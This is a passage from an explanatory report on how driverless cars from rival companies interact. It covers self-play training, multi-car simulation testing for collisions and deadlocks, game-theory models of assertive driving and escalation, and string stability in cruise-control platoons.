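In the Tartu version of this method, each simulated car has its own randomly chosen penalties for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable driving and other faults. The same network controls all the cars, but one may put avoiding collisions ahead of almost everything else while another largely ignores them. When controlling a car, the network receives that car's penalties but not those of the cars around it, so it has to cope with unfamiliar driving styles.

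This produced differences in behaviour. Cars in the lowest tenth of the range for the collision penalty were involved in 49% of collisions, though only 19% of pairs would include such a car if cars met at random. The other car's penalty made little difference. The researchers suggest this is because a careful driver has a limited ability to avoid a careless one.

A car that practises with many driving styles may still encounter only one convention. A timid car and a bold car may both follow the rule that the faster one goes first and differ only in how much room they leave. All the cars in the Tartu simulation learned together in one network, so they could share a private rule about priority despite their different styles, and the stop-line results suggest that they did. Practising with policies from separate training runs, preferably with different rewards and designs, would better prepare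 a car to meet a rival.

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks that a policy failed in simulation and retries them from an earlier moment with a different driving style, since a car may need to become bolder or more cautious well before the point of failure. The resulting policy did better in all eight kinds of traffic on the paper's benchmark and resolved many cases in which the original had run out of time. Making the original policy more aggressive did not achieve the same balance of safety and completed tasks. The method may well help a car get out of a standoff, but success in varied traffic doesn't show that two separately trained policies would choose compatible ways out.

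Other developers now train at least partly without human driving examples. *TerraTransfer* (2026) trains a self-play "teacher" policy using real road maps but no recorded trajectories or human actions. Another method that doesn't need human data is to train a single car among simulated traffic that isn't learning. *DriveZero* (2026) compares the two methods and finds no consistent advantage for self-play. A policy trained by the second method adapts to the simulator's built-in drivers, so whether two companies' cars end up with similar habits might depend on whether their simulators use the same ones.

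### What happens as driverless cars become common?

The influence of human conventions should weaken as driverless cars make up more of the traffic, but probably slowly. None of the experiments above seems to have tested this directly, so the argument relies on simple models.

Some driving conventions are either/or rules, such as who reverses on a narrow street. If everyone else follows the human rule, a company does better with its own rule only when more than half of its cars' encounters are with each other. No robotaxi company is close to that across a whole city, but it can happen in small areas. In a depot like the San Francisco car park where Waymos honked at one another, nearly every encounter is between cars from the same fleet.

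Habits that vary by degree can drift earlier. Suppose that human drivers wait 2 seconds before moving into a narrow stretch and the first driverless cars wait 6. Companies then record all the traffic around them, train their cars to copy the average wait, and repeat this with each update:

| Wait by driverless cars | 20% of traffic driverless | 80% of traffic driverless |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
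| After one update | 2.8 s | 5.2 s |
| After two updates | 2.2 s | 4.6 s |
| After three updates | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |

While most drivers are human, copying traffic quickly removes the driverless cars' peculiar habit. When most cars are driverless, the companies are largely copying one another's software, so the habit lasts much longer. If every car were driverless, nothing in this model would return the wait to 2 seconds.

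Driving systems that copy one another don't necessarily develop conflicting conventions. In this example, all the companies learn from the same streets, so their cars become more like each other even as they become less like human drivers. Conflict is more likely if each company learns mainly from its own cars or operates in different areas from its rivals. In the model, human driving also stays fixed, but people may learn to drive differently around robotaxis, which would change the human habits that the next policy copies.

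A driving policy can train without human influence long before human drivers become rare on real roads, because developers choose the simulated traffic. In pure self-play, every other car is a copy of the policy, even if 99% of drivers on real roads are human. Testing on real roads will then correct many of the policy's odd habits, but mainly those that cause trouble with people. If a person always waves or reverses before a standoff lasts 20 seconds, developers will never see in road tests among humans what the policy does after that. Two companies' cars could pass years of such tests while handling longer standoffs differently, and the companies could find out only when their cars meet on a narrow street.

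## What do simulated tests with several automated drivers reveal?

Simulated tests with several automated drivers reveal collisions and deadlocks that tests of a single automated car can miss. But the main published tests run the same software in every car, so they don't show how an ADS copes with a competitor's system.

### Why one automated car is not enough

Simulated tests usually place one automated car among scripted vehicles that follow a fixed course or a simple rule, such as keeping a set distance from the car ahead. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) concludes that simulators built on such simple models represent interactions between drivers poorly.

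*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a collision that a test with a scripted vehicle can miss. In the example, an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle whose course conflicts with its own. But when both cars have automated drivers, with the same starting points and destinations as before, they collide.

A scripted vehicle follows a fixed course, so the automated car only has to avoid it. When both cars react, each one's manoeuvre can spoil the other's. Suppose two cars are each 40 metres from a merge, travelling at 10 metres per second, so both will arrive in 4 seconds. If one is scripted, the automated car can slow to 8 metres per second and arrive a second after it. If both are automated and both slow down this way, they still arrive together.

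Scripted vehicles also cause crashes that reveal nothing about the software under test. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023) put one car running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, among vehicles that drove at constant speed and ignored everyone else. They recorded 1,109 scenarios with collisions in 240 hours of testing and judged Apollo at fault in none of them. In 1,097, the scripted vehicle hit the Apollo car from behind.

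### How DoppelTest searches for failures

Huai and colleagues' own program, DoppelTest, replaces the scripted cars with copies of Apollo. It gives each copy the positions of the others in place of what its sensors would detect. The cars therefore perceive one another perfectly, and the test can't reveal errors such as mistaking the front of a Zoox for its rear.

There are far too many possible scenarios to try them all, so DoppelTest uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with random scenarios, keeps the most promising ones, and alters and combines them to make new ones. Each scenario is a list in three parts:

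- a route and a starting time for each car;
- a route, a starting time and a walking speed for each pedestrian;
- the timing of the traffic lights.

One change might make a car start two seconds later, and another might add a fourth car. The algorithm can also move a car from one scenario into another.

The algorithm is more likely to keep scenarios in which the cars pass close to each other, make a variety of decisions (such as stopping or yielding), take routes that cross, or commit violations such as colliding or running a red light. A near miss can therefore carry over into the next round, where a small change in timing may turn it into a crash.

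DoppelTest found 165 scenarios with violations on a map of a real street in Sunnyvale, California. Huai and colleagues set aside 42 in which a scripted pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car, and attributed the other 123 to Apollo. Of these, 40 were failures one car could commit alone, mostly rolling through stop signs, and 83 were collisions. In 41 of the collisions, Apollo reacted too late when another road user changed direction, and in 19 it failed to plan around something moving slowly into its path.

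One of the collisions involved three cars, all running Apollo:

1. The first car had stopped in its lane. The second pulled into the oncoming lane to pass it, met the third car coming the other way, and stopped on the centre line to yield.
2. The third car treated the second as a static obstacle and pulled out to go around it. The first car was in the way, so the third car stopped on the centre line too.
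3. The second car no longer had anyone to yield to, so it carried on back into its own lane. By then the first car was moving at 10 metres per second, and the two collided.

In the 2007 Urban Challenge, MIT's car also treated a slow-moving rival as a static object. In the simulation, running identical software did not help the cars interpret each other's behavior. A third car with a different driving policy might have waited behind the second and prevented the crash, so mixing systems could prevent some failures as well as cause others.

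Huai and colleagues reason that if every vehicle runs the same ADS, a collision between them must reveal a fault in that ADS, so the developer doesn't have to work out which car was to blame. This reasoning would not hold for cars from two companies, because rules that are each sound can still conflict, as they did on the narrow street.

### How EVITA detects interactions

Cavaleri and colleagues' program, EVITA, also uses a genetic algorithm. It rewards scenarios that produce many interactions and different kinds of interaction from earlier scenarios. It also rewards using few cars, because a failure with two cars is easier to diagnose than one with eight. EVITA doesn't reward violations directly. The researchers argue that doing so leads DoppelTest to find the same problems repeatedly.

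EVITA counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path and something nearby probably caused the change. Detecting a change is harder with FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner, because it calculates a new path at every step of the simulation even if nothing has happened. EVITA measures the change by adding up the distances between the car's positions under the old and new plans at the same future moments.

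If the two plans differed by 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 metres at the next four moments, the total difference would be 3 metres. With a threshold of 2 metres, EVITA would count this as a change of plan and then check whether another car was close enough to explain it. With Apollo, EVITA can rely on the planner's messages, which include the reason for a new path.

EVITA sorts the interactions by the direction in which the end of a car's planned path moved, such as forwards, backwards or to one side. Some may be false positives, because a car can change its plan for an unrelated reason while another car is nearby. The researchers inspected a sample and judged that these had a negligible effect on their results.

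With Apollo on the Sunnyvale map, EVITA found more collisions than DoppelTest, and more varied ones:

| | Collisions | Distinct types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| **EVITA** | 53 | 14 |
| **DoppelTest** | 30 | 4 |

Each of the 14 crash types is a different combination of point of impact, relative speed and angle. These are physical differences, so fewer than 14 software faults may have caused them.

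The researchers also tested FrenetiX on five maps of highways and suburban roads. EVITA found more types of collision than DoppelTest on all five, and more collisions on four. On the fifth, a suburban map of Cologne, the difference in the number of collisions was not statistically significant. Most of the crashes happened at relative speeds of around 10 or 20 km/h.

Cavaleri and colleagues say these results confirm that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit that claim, but the Apollo results don't. With Apollo, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but found only 4 types of collision.

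These counts don't measure how often the systems would crash in ordinary driving, because both programs keep adjusting the scenarios to cause trouble. The collision rate within the simulation is also uncertain, because the researchers ran each experiment ten times but do not state whether the 53 collisions are a total or an average. EVITA generated roughly 500 scenarios per run with Apollo, so the rate could be about one collision per ten scenarios if 53 is an average, or one per hundred if it is a total.

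### Deadlocks between copies

Deadlocks need a different detector, because a stopped car may be waiting at a red light. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a stopped car as waiting for another if the other's predicted path conflicts with its own. If these links form a loop, such as A waiting for B while B waits for A, the program reports a deadlock. The researchers then watched the recordings to remove false alarms.

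They tested two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Roach learned to drive by reinforcement learning, while OpenCDA follows rules and lets its cars communicate. The table gives the average number of confirmed deadlocks from two hours of testing on each of four maps:

| | Random scenarios | Scenarios found by STCLocker |
|---|---|---|
| **Roach** | 5.4 | 46.4 |
| **OpenCDA** | 21.8 | 48.2 |

Communication evidently did not prevent deadlocks. In one highway case, an OpenCDA car slowed down to join a group of cars, and the group's leader slowed down to avoid it, until neither could proceed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's rules are sensitive to the order in which the cars make decisions.

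The table also shows why comparing systems by the failures a search finds is risky. OpenCDA had about four times as many deadlocks as Roach in random scenarios, but almost the same number after a deliberate search. The random scenarios better indicate how often deadlocks occur. At about a minute each, there would have been roughly 500 per system, so about 1% ended in deadlock for Roach and 4% for OpenCDA. Those percentages don't apply to real streets, because the researchers placed several automated cars close together at junctions, roundabouts and merges.

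*Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) shows a deadlock between three cars running the same ADS. The paper presents it as a demonstration of its testing software and doesn't report how often it happened. Three-car deadlocks matter because testing cars in pairs may not reveal them. If A waits for B, B waits for C and C waits for A, any two of the cars might have been able to proceed if the third had been absent.

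This would make a full test of rival systems laborious. The six companies in Austin allow 15 pairings of rival systems, but 50 combinations of three cars from at least two companies. Each combination would need testing on many road layouts, and again after major software updates.

### Why different systems rarely meet in simulation

No known published simulation puts two independently built systems, such as Apollo and Autoware, on the same road. Cavaleri and colleagues list testing interactions between different manufacturers' cars as a contribution, but all the cars in each run used the same software.

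Other projects come close to simulating independently built systems together. *Text2Scenario* (2025) tested Apollo, Autoware and two other systems, but ran each on its own simulation platform and counted its violations separately. *DMAVA* (2026) simulated several automated cars together, but all of them ran Autoware. The cross-play experiments described earlier mixed separately trained policies, but each experiment used a single training method. The 2007 Urban Challenge, which used real cars, may still be the best public test of independently built systems together.

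One obstacle is limited access to the software. Huai and colleagues describe Apollo as the only production-grade, open-source automated driving system for Level 4 driving, and Autoware as a research system. Waymo and Tesla keep their driving software private. Outside researchers could test Apollo with Autoware, but they would learn little about how a Waymo and a Tesla would interact.

The simulators are another obstacle. Apollo and FrenetiX were each built to work with a particular simulator, according to Cavaleri and colleagues. *DriveTester* (2024) reported that CARLA had no stable connection to Apollo and that LGSVL, the other main simulator in this field, had been discontinued.

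These technical problems look solvable. *Text2Scenario* connected both Apollo and Autoware to CARLA, and Cavaleri and colleagues wrote software to convert Apollo's maps into the format that FrenetiX uses. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) provides nine ready-made driving systems that researchers can install on one or more cars in CARLA. Drivora includes 12, and its scenario files have a separate software setting for each automated car. Neither paper reports a test that mixes different systems, but running one with research systems now seems to require effort more than invention.

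Commercial systems are harder to test together because a company would need its rival's cooperation, and no regulator appears to require such tests. DoppelTest suggests how two companies could cooperate without sharing code. Each could run its software on its own computers and exchange only the positions and movements of the simulated cars. They might still refuse, since a company that can run thousands of encounters with a rival's planner can learn exactly when that planner yields.

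A mixed test would also need the comparison with matched pairs suggested earlier for real streets, to separate clashes between systems from ordinary faults. This is easier in simulation, because after each failure between an Apollo car and an Autoware car, researchers could replay the scenario with two Apollo cars, and again with two Autoware cars. They would have to run each replay several times, because the same software can behave differently from one run to the next.

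## Does assertive driving pay, and could companies be drawn into escalation?

Assertive driving benefits a driver while most others give way, but the benefit disappears once too many of them are assertive too. This limits how far rival companies could push one another, though one fleet could still settle into always going first while another always waits. Competition for passengers could also make every fleet bolder, and companies face penalties mostly for crashes or broken laws, not for making someone else wait a few seconds.

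### Incidental, learned and designed exploitation

Exploitation is incidental when an assertive car gains from a cautious one without treating it differently from any other car. This probably happens wherever fleets with different driving styles share a street. If one company's cars accept a three-second gap and another's wait for five seconds, the first company's cars will go ahead more often, even if its engineers never considered the rival. Waymo's more assertive driving could affect Zoox or Tesla in this way, although Waymo says it made the change to avoid disrupting traffic.

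A self-driving system learns to exploit other cars when it finds in training that a certain kind of car yields, and starts driving more aggressively around that kind. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* reports simulations in which automated cars learned, from experience alone, how human drivers behave and how to influence them. The researchers rewarded the cars for outcomes that were good for all the vehicles, so the cars used this ability to help others merge. With a selfish reward, similar training could teach a car which drivers will yield if it drives aggressively.

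Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated what a purely self-interested car should do when it meets another car at a one-lane bridge. If the car commits to a policy and the other driver then chooses their own best response, the car's best policy is to cross first every time, even when the other driver has the right of way. A planner could arrive at this policy without any hostile instruction if it had a good model of the other driver and a reward that ignores the other driver's time.

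In designed exploitation, a company programs its cars to push harder against a rival's. None of the accounts of Waymo's and Tesla's driving describes such a rule. But this is weak evidence that no company has one, because outsiders would struggle to tell its effects from ordinary assertive driving, and the company would have no reason to publish it. Learned exploitation may be the more realistic worry, since it could develop without anyone at the company choosing or noticing it.

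### How many assertive cars can traffic support?

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price tried to explain why animals competing for food or territory often back down before one is badly hurt. Their work led to the hawk-dove game, in which "hawks" always fight and "doves" always retreat. Hawks do well among doves but badly among other hawks, so a population can settle on a stable mix of the two.

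Driving styles could spread in a similar way if companies copy whatever works. Suppose a fraction x of cars always go and the rest always yield, with the payoffs from the narrow street. The calculation is the same as for two cars that choose at random, with x in place of the probability that the other car goes. Assertive and cautious cars therefore do equally well when x = 2 / (C + 1), which is 20% if the cost of both cars going, C, is 9. The table shows why this share is stable:

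| Share of assertive cars | Payoff to an assertive car | Payoff to a cautious car | Style that does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.9 | −1.9 | Assertive |
| 20% | −1.8 | −1.8 | Equal |
| 30% | −2.7 | −1.7 | Cautious |

A company gains a lot by making its cars more assertive while everyone else is timid, but each company that follows gains less.

The stable share of assertive cars is slightly higher than the share that would be best overall. At C = 9, the average payoff across all cars is highest when 15% of them are assertive, but selfish choices bring the share to 20%. This raises the average loss per car only from 1.775 to 1.8, so in this model, companies that copy the more successful driving style do not escalate to a disastrous outcome.

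### When two fleets recognise each other

The stable mixture depends on every car facing the same population. A Waymo and a Cybercab look different, so each company could in principle make its cars more or less bold with the rival's cars than with everyone else, which would change the result completely.

At C = 9, companies A and B each do better by going when the other's cars go in less than 20% of their meetings, and by yielding when the other's cars go in more than 20%. If both go in exactly 20%, neither has a reason to change. But if B's rate falls to 19%, A's average payoff is −1.71 for going and −1.81 for yielding, so A's cars start going more often. Once A's rate is above 20%, B does better by yielding more, which makes going even better for A.

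The next table assumes that, with each software update, a company changes how often its cars go by 10 percentage points for every unit by which going outscored yielding:

| Updates | A's cars go | B's cars go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19% |
| 3 | 24% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 4% |
| 6 | 52% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% |

If A's rate had fallen first, the roles would have reversed. Either way, one fleet ends up always going and the other always yielding. Their conventions are then compatible, so the cars neither collide nor get stuck. Even B is better off than at the start, since its cars now lose 1 per meeting instead of about 1.8.

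The arrangement is unequal, however, because A's cars lose nothing and B's passengers wait every time. B can't improve its result by acting alone. If its cars stopped yielding while A's kept going, they would lose 9 instead of 1.

The company with more to lose from a crash is likely to end up in the worse role, yielding more often. Suppose A loses 19 in a crash and B loses 9. A should then yield whenever B's cars go in more than 10% of meetings, while B's threshold is still 20%. If both companies' cars start by going in 15% of meetings, A's best response is to yield more and B's is to go more. So a company that takes crashes more seriously than its rival, perhaps because it has just had a bad one, could find its cars waiting for the rival's.

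All this requires companies to adjust their cars to a particular rival, and most have had little reason to. In the hypothetical city described earlier, only 75 of ten million daily encounters were between a Waymo and a Tesla, so a company choosing a single level of boldness there would base it almost entirely on encounters with people.

### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) used game theory to study who yields at crosswalks. He imagined a 2050 in which driverless cars are normal but Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix are gridlocked. According to a summary from his university, UC Santa Cruz, pedestrians will be able to act with impunity around cars designed to avoid risk, which could slow driverless cars enough in cities to discourage people from adopting them.

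Under the chicken payoffs, the more reliably a car brakes, the less it deters people from walking in front of it. Suppose a pedestrian considers being hit 999 times as bad as a short wait. Stepping out then makes sense only if the chance that the driver won't stop is below 2 in 1,000. If one human driver in 100 is looking at a phone and won't stop, the pedestrian should wait. If a driverless car fails to stop only once in 100,000 times, the pedestrian should step out every time.

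*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models two road users who approach the same point and choose repeatedly whether to slow down. If they can signal their intentions only through their positions, the best strategy for both includes some chance of letting a collision happen. Without that threat, the other party could take advantage every time. The researchers suggest looking for milder penalties, such as squirting assertive pedestrians with a small water pistol on the car.

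Cooper and colleagues tested delay as the penalty. They paid people online to drive a virtual car across the one-lane bridge, with a self-driving car coming the other way. Each crossing earned 13 cents, minus a cent for every two seconds it took. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way, but the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision. Each participant played 20 rounds.

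About 85% of participants forced the car to give way at least once when it had priority. In the control group, where the car never retaliated, all 16 people who did this did it again. In the other group, the car retaliated in the next round by taking the bridge and blocking it for 18 seconds, and only 17 of the 31 people who had forced it to give way did so again. Only 32% of the control group described their own driving as fair, while 91% described the car's driving as fair.

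The experiment is good evidence that people will exploit a car once they learn that it always yields. It exaggerates how readily they would do so on a real road, because nobody could get hurt and the researchers paid participants for speed. The retaliating car also honked, so the delay may not have caused all of the change in behaviour.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, used real cars on a quiet Dutch road. The same professional driver approached participants in a car that either looked ordinary or carried a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker. Participants lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which they would still have pulled out in front of it. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when they thought the car was driving itself. After one group heard positive information about automated cars,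 its average accepted gap fell further, from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds.

Because the researchers kept the driving the same, the difference must have come from what participants expected of the automated car. They followed it no more closely than they followed the ordinary car, and Soni and colleagues suggest that people leave less room only where they expect the automated car to manage the spacing. But the study had just 18 participants, all experienced male drivers, and raising a hand did not commit them to pulling out.

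Recordings from public roads partly support this. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* found 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo, and 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of a human, and the difference remained when the researchers compared cars at similar speeds. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of Waymos (9% compared with 14%), when they should have been more common if drivers were recklessly exploiting Waymos. The researchers also acknowledge that Waymos leave more room ahead, which could affect the gaps that people accept.

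Some people exploit the cars' caution for reasons unrelated to traffic. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who spent six minutes punching the windows of a Waymo with three passengers inside. The car did not move until he stepped far enough away.

People therefore treat cautious cars differently, though the effect on ordinary driving looks moderate so far. We don't yet know whether an ADS does the same to a rival, but researchers could test this with Soni's disguise. They could drive an ordinary car past one company's robotaxis, with and without a rival's sensors on the car's roof. If the robotaxis accepted smaller gaps in front of the car when it was disguised, then either they had learned to treat the rival differently or their engineers had programmed them to.

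### How escalation could happen

Pressure to escalate would probably come first from passengers. In an early set of ratings and comments that Waymo collected in the Phoenix area, riders gave five stars to 70% of autonomous trips and complained about circuitous routes and shaky driving, according to Digital Trends. Passengers reward speed but also penalise rough driving, so the most assertive car won't necessarily get the best ratings.

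Driving less timidly can win business. The frequent passenger in Bindley's article avoided taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but she takes them there now that they drive more assertively.

Engineers might respond to such feedback by raising the planner's penalty for delay. They could also make a car more aggressive just by improving its software. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) observes that cars go from too conservative to too aggressive as engineers get better at optimising their objectives. A weak planner may miss a chance to push in that a stronger one would find. The paper proposes a courtesy term that penalises the car for making another driver worse off. In tests, cars with this term left more space when merging in front of a human.

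Rivals would then have to decide how to respond. In a game of chicken, the best response to a bolder opponent is to yield more, so escalation would stop almost immediately if it depended only on what happens when two cars meet. But a company whose cars yield more will have slower trips and may lose passengers to the bolder fleet, which gives it a reason to make its own cars bolder too.

Suppose this competition doubles the commercial cost of delay for every company. A collision is then as bad as 4.5 units of delay, down from 9. The stable share of assertive cars rises from 20% to 36%, and the chance that both cars go when two meet rises from 4% to 13%. That is a serious deterioration, but the share of assertive cars would keep rising only if passengers became less patient every time the cars got faster.

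Retraining could add a second push. Suppose human drivers leave a two-second gap, and each company trains its cars to leave gaps 10% shorter than the average in its latest recordings. The first update brings the cars to 1.8 seconds. Later updates then copy traffic that includes those bolder cars:

| Share of traffic that is driverless | Gap after the first update | Gap after three updates | Gap in the long run |
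|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.80 s | 1.76 s | 1.76 s |
| 80% | 1.80 s | 1.55 s | 1.29 s |
| 100% | 1.80 s | 1.46 s | Shrinks until it reaches a safety limit |

As in the earlier example of copied waiting times, human habits keep the gap nearly steady while most drivers are human. Once most cars are driverless, the effect of a small preference for being quicker than average keeps compounding. The steadying effect of human drivers could weaken if they also became pushier in response to bolder robotaxis.

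Escalation between robotaxi companies would involve two risk factors that Hammond and colleagues treat separately: competition that selects for undesirable behaviour, and feedback between systems that adapt to one another. So far, there is evidence only of the beginning of such escalation. Waymo collects ratings and has made its cars more assertive, but none of the accounts describes a company making its cars more assertive because a rival had done so.

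### Which restraints apply to small gains?

A large fleet can gain many hours of driving time by taking a few seconds at a time from other drivers. In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo reported more than 450,000 driverless trips a week. If bolder driving saved 20 seconds on each, the company would gain 2,500 hours a week, equivalent to about 15 extra cars running around the clock. The delay would be spread over many other road users, few of whom would lose enough time to complain.

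A single serious crash can wipe out years of small gains. If an hour of a robotaxi's time is worth $30, those 2,500 hours are worth about $3.9 million a year. If a serious crash costs the company $20 million in damages and lost business, the bolder setting pays only if it causes fewer than one extra such crash every five years. These values are invented, but they suggest that crash liability strongly discourages any manoeuvre that noticeably raises the risk of injury.

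Pushing in front of a car that always brakes may hardly raise the risk of liability for a crash. Liability therefore gives a company good reason to be careful around a distracted human, but much less reason to be careful around a rival's cautious robotaxi, which is easier to exploit.

Recalls and investigations also tend to concern danger or clear violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), an opinion column, mentions Waymo recalls over cars that drove into highway construction zones, flooded roads, gates and telephone poles. NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymos that allegedly passed stopped school buses, and schools in Austin reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit. Unlike passing a stopped school bus, going first on a narrow street usually breaks no specific rule, so an investigator would have no violation to count.

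Even trying to push past the police may bring no formal penalty. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* gives more detail on the motorway incident described earlier. Officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a Waymo edged towards an opening beside their cars, and one officer swerved to block it. Potter found no report of a citation, but a passenger's video had more than 3.3 million views.

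Behaviour that causes no crash can therefore still damage a company's reputation, if people notice it. In Santa Monica, residents near Waymo's charging stations complained about the constant beeping and humming until city officials demanded that the sites close for part of the day, and Waymo and the city sued each other. Those residents heard the noise every day, whereas a driver who loses three seconds to a Waymo has much less reason to organise and may not realise that the car pushed in.

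Rival companies are better placed than individual drivers to respond to assertive driving, because their fleets meet repeatedly. Suppose two fleets normally take turns, each turn is worth 1 unit, and a car from one fleet pushes in when it should have waited. If the other company always notices and takes two extra turns in return, the first company loses more than it gains. But if the other company notices only one case in ten, it would have to take more than ten extra turns each time it notices to make pushing in a net loss.

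Cooper's bridge experiment shows that retaliation can work, but a robotaxi company would find it hard to copy. The car in the experiment blocked the bridge, which delayed it too. On a public street, that would hold up paying passengers and everyone behind them, and the company would have to defend the policy in court if someone got hurt. Cars could also mistake a late stop for an attempt to push in, so two companies that both meant to take turns could punish each other.

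Keeping records is safer than retaliating. A human driver who pushes in is usually hard to trace afterwards, but a robotaxi belongs to an identifiable company and drives like the rest of its fleet. The other company's cameras also record the encounter. If two fleets met 75 times in a day and each were equally likely to go first, it would be unlikely for one to go first 50 or more times by chance.

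The slower rival would still have to check that the bolder company's cars weren't arriving first more often. It could then publish the figures, much as Tesla published clips of other companies' cars entering its cars' lanes. Publicity would give the bolder company a reason to care about small gains in priority even when nobody had crashed. But the rival could also respond privately by making its own cars less willing to wait.

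## What do mismatched styles do to traffic flow and crashes?

Mismatched driving styles can make traffic smoother or rougher, depending on which styles meet and which car is in front. A few cars that follow smoothly can damp a stop-and-go wave that the drivers around them would have amplified. But a car that brakes abruptly is dangerous in front of one that follows closely, even if each would be safe among cars that drive the same way. No public test seems to have measured either effect between rival robotaxis, so the evidence comes from cruise control, crashes in which human drivers hit driverless cars, and simulations.

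### How a speed disturbance grows along a line of cars

When a car slows briefly, the car behind it slows too, and the disturbance passes back along the line. The follower's gain is its change in speed divided by that of the car ahead. If the car ahead slows by 5 km/h and the follower slows by 6 km/h, the gain is 1.2.

A car may match a slow change of speed closely but overreact to a quick one, so engineers calculate its gain, the size of its speed change relative to that of the car ahead, at every frequency of disturbance. If no car's gain exceeds 1 at any frequency, the line has string stability, meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes back. *Adaptive Control of Heterogeneous Platoons with Guaranteed Collision Avoidance* (2025) writes this condition as |G(jω)| ≤ 1 for every frequency ω, where |G(jω)| is the gain at that frequency.

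The gains multiply along the line. For ten cars with a gain of 1.1:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

A 5 km/h slowdown grows to about 13 km/h by the tenth car. If five of the ten cars have a gain of 0.8 instead:

1.1⁵ × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.53

The slowdown then shrinks to about 2.6 km/h. The order of the cars doesn't change that final figure, but if the five amplifying cars come first, the slowdown reaches 8 km/h in the middle of the line.

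A mixture of two driving styles can even be steadier than either style alone. Suppose company A's cars have a gain of 1.1 for slow changes in speed and 0.9 for quick ones, and company B's cars have the reverse. A line of ten cars from either company would amplify one kind of change to 2.6 times its original size. A line with five cars from each would shrink both kinds by about 5%, because 1.1⁵ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.95.

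Following distance is a part of driving style that directly affects the gain. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, analyse a simple model in which each car steers its speed towards the one that suits its current gap. The line is string stable if the time gap is at least twice the relaxation time, which is roughly how long the car takes to correct its speed. With a relaxation time of 1 second, the model's equations give:

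| Time gap | Largest gain of one car | Growth over ten cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1.15 | 4.2 times |
| 1.5 s | 1.03 | 1.4 times |
| 2.0 s | Never above 1 | None |

When the car ahead holds a constant speed, all three versions return to the right speed and distance after a disturbance, so a company that tested one car this way would not discover that a line of them amplifies braking.

These calculations are linear, meaning they assume that doubling the slowdown ahead doubles the follower's response. That is reasonable for small changes around a steady speed, but not when cars brake as hard as they can, stop or change lanes. The simple version also assumes that each car responds only to the one directly ahead, and always in the same way.

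### Road tests of cruise control

Most real measurements come from adaptive cruise control (ACC), which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a lead car through a set pattern of speed changes, and the researchers fitted a mathematical model to its response. All seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings.

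The researchers then put seven identical cars behind a leader, all at the shortest setting. When the leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one before. The last car slowed by about 25 mph and fell below its ACC's minimum speed, so the driver had to take over. The slowdown grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars, an average gain of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted a slowdown of only 21 mph for the last car, so such simulations may understate the problem.

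This failure occurred even in lines of identical cars, so it doesn't require mismatched styles. But the seven models differed in how fast they enlarged a disturbance. In simulations at the shortest following setting, one model's ACC switched off in any line of more than four vehicles, while another's kept working in lines of up to 15. Replacing some cars of the first model with the second should slow the growth. But if every car has a gain above 1 at the same frequency, a disturbance at that frequency will grow in any mixture of them.

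Groups of mixed makes have also been unstable. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test in Sweden in which five ACC cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react and were clearly string unstable. Ten ACC cars tested in Hungary were also string unstable. A later analysis of several experiments found that longer time gaps promoted stability. Gunter's cars were unstable even at their longest gap setting, though most amplified the disturbance more slowly there. The choice of following gap may therefore matter as much as the manufacturer.

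A car designed to smooth traffic can do so even when everyone around it drives differently. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), 21 or 22 cars drove around a circular track 260 metres long, and one controlled car damped the stop-and-go wave that formed.

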